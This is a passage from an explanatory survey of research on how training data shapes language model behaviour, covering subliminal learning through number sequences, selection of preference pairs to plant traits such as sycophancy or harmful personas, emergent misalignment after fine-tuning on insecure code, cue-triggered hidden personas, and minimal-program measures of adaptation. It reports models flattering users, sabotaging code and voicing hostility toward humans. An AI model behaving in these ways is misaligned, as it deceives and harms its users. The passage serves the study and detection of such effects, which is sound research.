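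*Subliminal Effects* (2026), a presentation from a Stanford reading group, lists the remaining steps. The researchers divide each score by the length of the responses, discard the pairs with negative scores, and keep a fixed fraction of the rest, those with the highest scores. They then train a student model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, without ever giving it the trait prompt.

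### Why weak correlations add up

The explanation for why this works starts from a regularity in language models. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables of the scores that models give to many responses after many prompts. They found that far fewer numbers than the tables contain are enough to reproduce them approximately. They could even generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. Aden-Ali and colleagues express the regularity as

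log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) is a vector (a list of numbers) for the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a vector of the same length for the request and response. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. About 10,000 entries capture most of the structure.

The effect of a trait prompt is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt. A pair's score is approximately v · (ψ(p, chosen) − ψ(p, rejected)), which measures how far the difference between the two responses points in that direction. For almost every pair, the difference points slightly towards or away from the trait by chance.

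Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add the working hypothesis that fine-tuning hardly changes the vectors for requests and responses, and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, in the direction of the sum of the training examples. If that sum points towards v, the model would start to behave without the prompt as it previously did with it.

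An idealised calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each pair's difference is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along v is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. In a random subset of 25,000 pairs, these components mostly cancel and add up to something like 1.6, while the sum of the full vectors has a length of about 158. If a curator instead keeps 25,000 pairs whose components along v average +0.01, their sum along v is 250, while the rest of the sum still has a length of about 158. No single pair stands out, but the trait is now the largest part of what a model would learn from the subset. In real data, the pairs also share a component towards whatever the annotators liked, which does not cancel.

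Aden-Ali and colleagues think this is why preference data suits the method better than demonstrations do. The vectors for demonstrations tend to point in similar directions, which leaves less to choose from. They also prove that if the linear approximation holds and the scoring model is close to the student's starting point, any student that nearly minimises the training loss on the selected pairs will shift its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the prompt would cause. Shetty (2026) summarises this theorem in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*.

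The theorem concerns the direction of the change and does not predict how often the student will mention owls, which depends on the training settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the owl experiment with several datasets and varied the penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point. Students trained on the same pairs barely picked up the trait with a weak penalty but developed a clear liking for owls with a stronger one. The linear account explains well why selection can work at all, but it leaves much of the size of the effect unexplained.

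### Animals, languages and flattery

Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They scored its examples with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 and kept the top tenth. For the animal traits, they removed every example that mentioned the animal. They then asked the students ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned the animal. In one of Shetty's examples, a student gives sensible advice about budgeting and then warns of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

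For the language traits, the trait prompt told the scoring model to answer only in a language such as Spanish, and the researchers restricted the training data to English. Students trained on the selected pairs still answered in the language named in the prompt. A filter for mentions of an animal might miss an indirect reference, but an English dataset contains no Spanish answers for a student to copy. The method also worked for harmful personas.

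The selected pairs also influenced other models, including ones from different families. This fits the hypothesis that models represent requests and responses in similar ways, but it would also happen if some of the pairs contain faint cues that any model can pick up. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues filtered references to Catholicism out of training data and still found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in 200. With a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. Such cues would make the effect easier to explain, but the choice of examples would still convey the trait.

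In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They trained five models on the selection, four of them unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. Training on the selected pairs increased sycophancy compared with both the original model and a control trained on random subsets. Sycophancy is a better test of values than a favourite animal, because it affects what an assistant does when honesty and the user's approval conflict.

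Feng and colleagues also compared equal-sized subsets of model-written preference pairs. The preferred answers came from a model with an owl prompt and the rejected ones from the same model without it, and they removed answers with signs of owls. Training on a random 4,000 of these pairs barely transmitted the trait, while training on the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs transmitted it clearly in nearly all settings. Selection therefore strengthens the signal even when every preferred answer comes from a source with the trait.

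### A large ceiling and a short rule

Choosing the sycophancy subset's 25,000 pairs from 740,000 could convey at most about 158,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. It conveys far less because a fixed rule determines the selection. Apart from a few bits for the cutoff and settings, the choice reveals no more about the curator than the trait prompt does.

The sycophancy prompt has 24 words. Hu and colleagues measured about four bits per token on similar prompts, assuming their figures use the usual natural-logarithm units. That is slightly above the range assumed for LIMA, since a short text gives a model little context for its predictions. At this rate the prompt takes about 130 bits, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. The prompt resembles the rule of keeping the longest items in a pool, except that it describes a disposition.

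Tulu 2.5 contains subsets that make a model mention elephants, answer in Spanish or flatter the user, and a curator can select any of them by changing one sentence. The pool alone therefore does not determine which of these traits a model will have. Developers probably make weaker selections like this all the time, for instance when they filter data with a model that has its own instructions about what counts as good. The experiments do not show how strong such accidental effects are, because the researchers deliberately chose the highest-scoring pairs.

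### Number sequences that pass on a trait

The research on selection followed a discovery about model-written data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but did not have the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the data was computer code or mathematical reasoning.

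The linear account covers this case too. The teacher samples its numbers with the owl prompt in place, so on average the sequences are slightly more probable with the prompt than without it. Each sequence points only weakly towards the trait, but thousands of them add up to a strong signal. Logit-linear selection searches an existing dataset for such examples, whereas here the teacher generates them.

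Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to find the trait, but neither method detected it reliably. They also found that the number sequences passed on the trait only if teacher and student came from the same base model. Sequences from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. Feng and colleagues later found a small effect across different base models when they trained Llama and Qwen students on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a cat prompt. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

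The sequences therefore work mostly as a code that only a closely related model can decode. A human reader or an unrelated model can learn almost nothing about the trait from them. Goldman and Kearns excluded codes that depend on a prior arrangement between teacher and learner, and shared weights have a similar effect.

### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

Most of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments, it was weak at low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones, and weak again at high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best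 at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

They also found that the effect depended on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on number sequences from a teacher with a wolf prompt, keeping the student's default system prompt, which identifies it as Qwen. With that prompt, the fine-tuned student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the weights added in training at just the word "Qwen".

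Feng and colleagues dispute the first of these findings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the trait transferred best at the lowest ranks and steadily less well as the rank rose. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data.

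| Animal | What training could change | Number sequences | Students' answers showing the preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | LoRA, rank 8 | 10,000 | 62 |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large changes | 10,000 | 78 |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87 |
| Cat | All weights | 25,800 | 3 |
| Owl | LoRA, rank 256 | 250,000 | 96 |
| Owl | All weights | 1,000,000 | 86 |

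Repeating the same data was less effective than adding more. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise each sequence when there are few, but that learning their shared tendency is simpler when there are many. Limiting how much the student can change has a similar effect, which would explain why the penalty raised the figure from 0% to 78%.

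These results show that subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues are right that it is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate at which each student expressed the trait most strongly while still writing coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts held-out data. With that choice, the preference for cats still transferred well at low ranks, but the preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. Feng and colleagues also tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their results do not contradict the finding about context.

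### Thousands of examples for one sentence

These experiments used larger sets than LIMA's thousand examples. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs, Feng and colleagues selected between 4,000 and about 37,000, and the sets of number sequences contained between 10,000 and a million sequences. The experiments show that the choice of examples can carry information about a trait, but not that a choice of a thousand examples would carry much.

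The idealised calculation suggests why weak signals need large sets. The sum along the trait direction grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the length of the random remainder grows only with its square root. With 1,000 pairs, the sum would be 10 and the remainder about 32, so the trait would be a minor part of what the student learned. With 25,000 pairs, the sum was 250 and the remainder 158. Hand-written examples that openly display a trait do not have this problem, because each one points strongly in the intended direction.

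Weak signals may still be easy to read with the right tools. Hu and colleagues prove that when a teacher with a system prompt writes a dataset, no other prompt predicts the data better on average. In principle, one can therefore find the hidden prompt by searching for the text that makes the data most probable. Their method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that replace the system prompt and make the data as probable as possible. They then ask the same model to repeat its system prompt in words, building the answer one sentence at a time and keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

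They tried this on number sequences from teachers with prompts about cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. For a cat dataset, it described an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats". With the recovered texts as system prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for the default one. A similar earlier method succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while seven other prompt-search methods never recovered the animal's name.

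SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had almost no effect on the students trained on them, so the data contained information that ordinary fine-tuning did not use. When Hu and colleagues added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, students that had shown no effect picked up the trait. They suspect that both changes make it easier for a student to learn something equivalent to a new system prompt. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect occurs at tokens the student sees in both training and testing.

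The losses that Hu and colleagues report give a rough estimate of the signal's strength. On average, a token of the number data took about 0.15 fewer bits to encode with the true prompt than with the default one. A sequence of ten three-digit numbers has around 40 tokens, so each sequence gives about six bits of evidence for the true prompt over the default. An observer who could compute these probabilities would need only a few sequences to tell that the teacher had an unusual prompt. Identifying the animal is harder, because much of the saving is unrelated to the animal. One of the unsuccessful methods produced gibberish that achieved about 60% of the saving without naming any animal.

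The cat prompt has about 30 tokens, or 120 bits at the measured rate. Someone who already knew that the hidden prompt named one of the four animals could predict the rest of the text and would need only two bits to learn which animal it was. The 10,000 sequences therefore use far more bits than the message needs, and most of those bits record the random choice of digits.

SALVE also worked on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a text from which another model could infer the trait. Texts recovered from random pairs were nearly always generic. However, the recovered texts are not fully reliable. One included a promise only to compliment the user, but also the phrase "very judgmental about carbs", which was not in the trait prompt.

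Even so, some small changes in values may not fit into a sentence. Hu and colleagues mainly studied datasets whose hidden trait came from a short prompt, so there was a short text to find. They point out that a single prompt can express much less than fine-tuning can, and that a recovered prompt may describe only the most prominent effect of a dataset. The values of a person who selected examples case by case might have no short summary.

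### Old tendencies and new abilities

Syla and Li argue that these effects bring out tendencies the model already had, rather than transmitting entirely new information. The first half of this claim has good support. A system prompt produces the same traits without any training, so the model must already be able to express them. Feng and colleagues also found that at low and intermediate ranks, one or two directions of change in each weight matrix usually accounted for nearly all of a student's new preference for an animal. Such a simple change could hardly contain everything the student says about owls.

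The second half is true only in a narrow sense of "information". As with the URIAL prompt, the model can already express many traits, but something has to select one of them, and the few bits that specify the selection were not in the model before.

A reader who commented on the summary by Cloud and colleagues proposed a test of whether a student can also learn something the original model did not contain. The reader suggested teaching a teacher model an invented constant with a couple of hundred digits, then checking whether a student could learn to recite it from unrelated text. The reader expected that it could not, and Cloud and colleagues replied that they also doubted a student could learn an arbitrarily long number this way.

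In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an arbitrary function, a small neural network with 420 randomly chosen parameters that computes four output numbers from four input numbers. No pre-training text could have described this function, and a teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The researchers then had the teacher answer ordinary requests and continue lists of words, removed every output that contained digits or words from the task, and trained a student on the rest.

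When the student learned from the teacher's text, it answered in the right format, with four numbers, but its numbers were no better than always guessing the average. When it learned instead from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 candidate tokens at each position, it explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A sampled token is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the probabilities can hold many more bits about the teacher. New abilities can therefore pass from teacher to student, but in this test they did so only when the data was much richer than text.

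Text alone was enough to improve an ability that the student already had in a weak form. Training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised students' accuracy at counting from 27% to 60%. Answers from an untrained teacher, tested in a slightly different setup, brought no improvement. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that did as well as the trained students on this task or on the random function, so an instruction cannot always convey the content of such data.

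In their last example on this question, the researchers trained a teacher to answer in French if a request contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The original model could already recognise women's names and write French, but the link between them was new and arbitrary. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name from the teacher's training data, and for none with a man's name. The rule fits in one short sentence, but passing it on through sampled numbers without the probabilities took 4.5 million sequences.

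## Insecure-code training: narrow examples that change broad behaviour

A trait hidden in number sequences or preference pairs usually takes thousands of examples to pass on, because each example is only weak evidence of it. Examples that openly display bad conduct are stronger evidence, and they can affect behaviour far outside their own subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025 and published it in Nature in January 2026, as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which users asked for help with ordinary Python tasks and the assistant replied with code that contained an unrequested security flaw, without warning them. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

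According to a summary by Nature Asia, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In one answer it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

The chosen set has eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers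 were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, which is still a large increase from the original model, which almost never answers this way.

### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues trained one of their two kinds of control model on secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says the secure and insecure sets contain the same user requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that they share less than 5% of their prompts. The two sets may therefore differ in their tasks as well as in the quality of their code.

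The other control is more informative because it keeps the insecure code and changes only the requests. In one example, the user teaches a course on secure coding and needs vulnerable code to show students. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on this "educational" set write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A habit of writing insecure code is therefore not enough to produce that misalignment. Because the requests differ, the same code shows an assistant sabotaging its users in the original set and doing what they ask in the educational set.

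The number of bits that separate the two sets of requests depends on what the reader already has. A reader who has the code and both sets needs one bit to learn which set the developer used. A reader who has only the code and the original requests needs an instruction for producing the other set, such as "Make each user ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, in varied words." This instruction is about 20 tokens long, or 80 bits at the four bits per token measured for short prompts.

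Reproducing the exact wording would take far more bits. The example about the secure coding course adds about 25 tokens to the request. If each of the 6,000 requests had its own wording of that length, the additions would total 150,000 to 450,000 bits, at one to three bits per token. Nearly all of these bits specify which of many equivalent phrasings the researchers used. The code is the same in both sets and would add another 600,000 bits, assuming the answers averaged 100 tokens at one bit each. So out of several hundred thousand bits, about 80 describe the difference that determined how the model treated people in unrelated conversations.

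### What an answer reveals about its author

*The persona selection model* can account for this, because it treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. In an idealised version, a learner sees answers y to requests x and compares a malicious character M with a helpful one H:

log₂ [P(M | data) / P(H | data)] = log₂ [P(M) / P(H)] + Σ log₂ [P(y | x, M) / P(y | x, H)]

Suppose M slips a security hole into half of its answers to ordinary requests, while H does so by accident in one answer out of 50. M is then 25 times as likely as H to give an insecure answer, so each such answer provides 4.6 bits of evidence for M. Even if the learner began by considering H a million times as likely as M, a gap of 20 bits, five insecure answers would make M the more likely character. If the user asks for vulnerable code, both characters provide it, so the ratio is 1 and each example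 provides zero bits. Even 6,000 such examples would provide no evidence about the character.

Real fine-tuning is much less efficient than this, since five examples of insecure code do not have such an effect. There are also more than two possible characters, because an author of insecure code might be careless, incompetent or joking. But the calculation shows how changing the request can cancel the evidence in thousands of otherwise identical answers.

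Later tests of the educational control found some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and confirmed that it behaved well on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%, so the original result holds up better for that model.

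Nadaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both sets. The first training step on the insecure set moved the model about 7% further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational set. After 375 steps, however, models trained on the insecure set gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational set, the reverse of the expected order. The framing of the request clearly matters in GPT-4o, but it does not have the same effect in every model.

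### Fewer examples and smaller changes to the weights

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked misalignment as the number of training examples grew. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 insecure examples, in batches of 128 and with one pass through the data, and compared versions saved during training with models trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models they tested, became misaligned in both runs. After about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill but showed no significant misalignment. Qwen3-235B became misaligned after about 1,500 examples in one run and 3,100 in the other.

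The narrow habit thus appeared before the broad change. The number of distinct examples and the amount of training both increase with every step, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The amount of training evidently matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on the same examples at 3% of the usual learning rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept nearly all of its coding performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

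Other kinds of data have stronger effects than code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education made more than 40% of answers from OLMo 3 7B misaligned, compared with under 5% before. OLMo 3 7B is far smaller than the models Schreiber and Goldstein found susceptible. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. The code format produced about half as much misalignment on average. Part of the apparent effect of the subject therefore comes from how closely the training data resemble the test questions.

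In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000 to measure how much of the data has to be bad to cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples), but for health advice 25% bad answers was enough (1,500 examples). They also produced misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The grader's score contains far fewer bits than a written answer. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

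The change to the weights can be small as well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which a single rank-1 low-rank adapter was enough. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, that means training one column and one row, or about 10,000 numbers instead of 26 million. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research that achieved the effect with one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. They also cite experiments without training, in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt made 2% to 17% of answers misaligned. Examples of insecure code in the prompt had no such effect.

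### Harmless answers that add up to a person

The training examples need not show any bad conduct. Dubiński and colleagues describe a set of 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer looks harmless on its own. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 90 examples, which also asked for an unusual answer format, and about 3,000 ordinary ones. The model behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned.

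Ninety answers can be plenty to identify one person. If one person in ten would give a particular answer, that answer carries 3.3 bits of information about who is speaking. Ten such independent answers carry 33 bits, enough to single out one person among eight billion. The examples only need to identify Hitler, because the base model already contains information about his opinions. Similarly, *the persona selection model* reports that a model trained to use archaic bird names also produced the statement that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

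Some shifts are harder to explain as the model identifying a particular person. *Position* (2026) describes training on unusual but harmless tastes. In an example that Li and colleagues give from such a dataset, the assistant is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. After training on such aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned, similar to the 4.01% that other researchers had reported for insecure code. Perverse taste may be weak evidence of a perverse character. Or it may be that any odd fine-tuning data can disrupt a model's usual behaviour, in which case a few percent of misaligned answers would be little evidence of malice in the insecure code.

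The examples don't have to feature the assistant either. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits sometimes transferred to the assistant.

### Characters from pre-training

If fine-tuning makes the assistant more likely to behave like one of the characters the base model can portray, the assistant will also tend to show that character's other habits. This would explain how training on code can change answers about money or boredom. There is good evidence that representations of such characters exist before fine-tuning and help cause these changes.

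Wang and colleagues broke the activations of GPT-4o down into about two million features, using a tool they had trained on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad answers. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not just a loss of learned refusals.

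Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested the mechanism during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then removed them from the model's activations while training it on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, so it may have prevented the model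 from depicting any bad character. Because Nadaf started from a post-trained model, his experiment does not show that the directions came from pre-training.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to traits such as evil and sycophancy in successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, and found them within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Directions from early versions could still steer the fully post-trained model, though the directions became more refined over the rest of pre-training.

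Li and colleagues found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from that data and how evil the answers were. Models given a system prompt to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. They therefore reject the idea that the model simply switches to an evil persona.

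These results fit the idea that different data strengthen different characters, each more likely to appear in some contexts than in others. They count against a single villainous character that takes over every conversation. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often give harmful advice. Distance predicts where the change will appear, but it does not explain why a model trained on faulty code becomes hostile rather than merely careless.

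### How great and how lasting the change is

These experiments are strong evidence that post-training can greatly alter a model's behaviour with little data. A few thousand examples, or 90 in the Hitler case, changed answers on subjects that the examples never mentioned, and about 80 bits of framing largely prevented this change in GPT-4o. Some people conclude that so little data can also greatly alter a model's values. This is less certain if values are lasting tendencies, because the effect is often easy to reverse.

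After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment almost vanished within 35 steps of four examples each. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover even faster, after only 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again with further training on bad advice. A few examples can therefore appear to restore good values when the model has partly responded to a superficial difference.

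Even a genuine recovery on the standard questions may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with cues that resembled their bad training data:

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
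| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | "Fishing trip" in place of "road trip" | 0 | 8.7 |

The last row comes from a single question, and the others are averages over eight questions. Mixing in good data hid much of the misalignment without removing it. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, but even after 10,000 examples the model kept a trace of misalignment that the original GPT-4o did not have.

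A short instruction during training can hide a character in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the one used in training. A system prompt telling models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

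So the change is broad and takes few examples to produce, but it varies with the model, the format of the data and the wording of the question. It can disappear from ordinary conversation after a little more training and still return in contexts that resemble the original examples.

### Choosing a character and deciding when it appears

A second conclusion is that so little training only selects among values the model learned in pre-training. The evidence supports this as an explanation of where the values come from. Nobody could teach a model Hitler's outlook from scratch with 90 answers on topics such as composers, and a reward for wrong answers contains no description of a malicious person. The early persona directions and the features linked to villains in web text also support this explanation.

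Pre-training teaches a model to act like either a saboteur or a conscientious programmer, and the choice between them is important because it affects what users experience.

Post-training can also create links between a character and a context that pre-training gives no reason to expect. Web text presumably does not link fish to malice in general, yet training on poisonous fish recipes made GPT-4o more likely to give harmful answers about fishing trips and maritime business. The model learned when to be malicious from the recipes, though the malice itself may have come from pre-training. Such rules are part of a model's values, because an assistant that is kind except on topics related to the sea has different values from one that is always kind.

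Quick reversals are weak evidence of how much information a good character requires. The 140 examples of secure code reversed the bad behaviour of a model that OpenAI had already made into a well-behaved assistant with far more training, and that assistant was probably still easy to recover. The same examples might have much less effect on a base model without that training.

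## Short programs and thirteen parameters: how few bits can be enough

We can find out more directly how much information an adaptation needs by looking for the shortest description of the change that still works. Several teams have done this, mostly for school mathematics and similar tests, and their results are the best evidence that very little information can be enough. In one experiment, 26 bytes of trained weights raised a model's score to 91% on a mathematics test.

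### The shortest program that reaches a score

The wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis leaves open what counts as knowledge and how small a change has to be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced both with a length that they could measure. They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring function that rates answers. A program's score is its average rating over inputs drawn with those probabilities. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the score is the share of right answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

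C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights W:

C(T_δ | W) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to W) ≥ δ }

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | W) ≤ b, which means that a program of at most b bits can use the model to score δ on the task. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | W) is the information the model contains about the task.

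The hypothesis is then that a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, for a small b and a high δ, to many useful tasks that are complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how small b must be, so they report how the score rises with program length. This also lets them answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that skills keep improving with more examples. A short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even when doing it very well takes a long one.

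No general algorithm can find the shortest program. But the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the complexity, so the team tried to write short ones.

### Prompts, training sets and adapters as programs

To compare very different ways of adapting a model, the team wrote each as a Python script plus a file that the script loads, and counted the bits in both. They did not count the bits in Python libraries. A researcher could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library, but the most specialised library the team used only compresses text.

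It does so by arithmetic coding. Imagine the line from 0 to 1. The model divides it among all possible first tokens and gives each token a stretch as long as its probability. The encoder goes to the stretch of the actual first token, divides that stretch in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. It then writes down any number inside the final stretch. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final stretch has a length of 1/16, and pointing to it takes about four bits. Predictable text ends in a longer stretch, which needs fewer digits. (To save time, the team calculated the lengths from the model's probabilities and did not write out the codes.)

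When the adaptation is a prompt, the file holds a compressed explanation of the task, some worked examples, or both, as in the URIAL prompt. The script unpacks the text and puts it before every question. When the adaptation is a training set, the script unpacks the examples and trains the model on them batch by batch, as Bob does with Alice's data. When it is an adapter, such as the small additions to the weights in LoRA, the file holds the trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each.

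### Half a kilobyte for school mathematics

The team applied these methods to three open models (SmolLM3 with three billion parameters and two sizes of Olmo3), all taken after the first stage of pre-training. The tasks were the GSM8K word problems, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as using only lowercase letters. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems.

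| Pre-trained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics, best score | 5 × 10⁶ | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Instructions, best score | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |
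| SmolLM3 | Mathematics, best score | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

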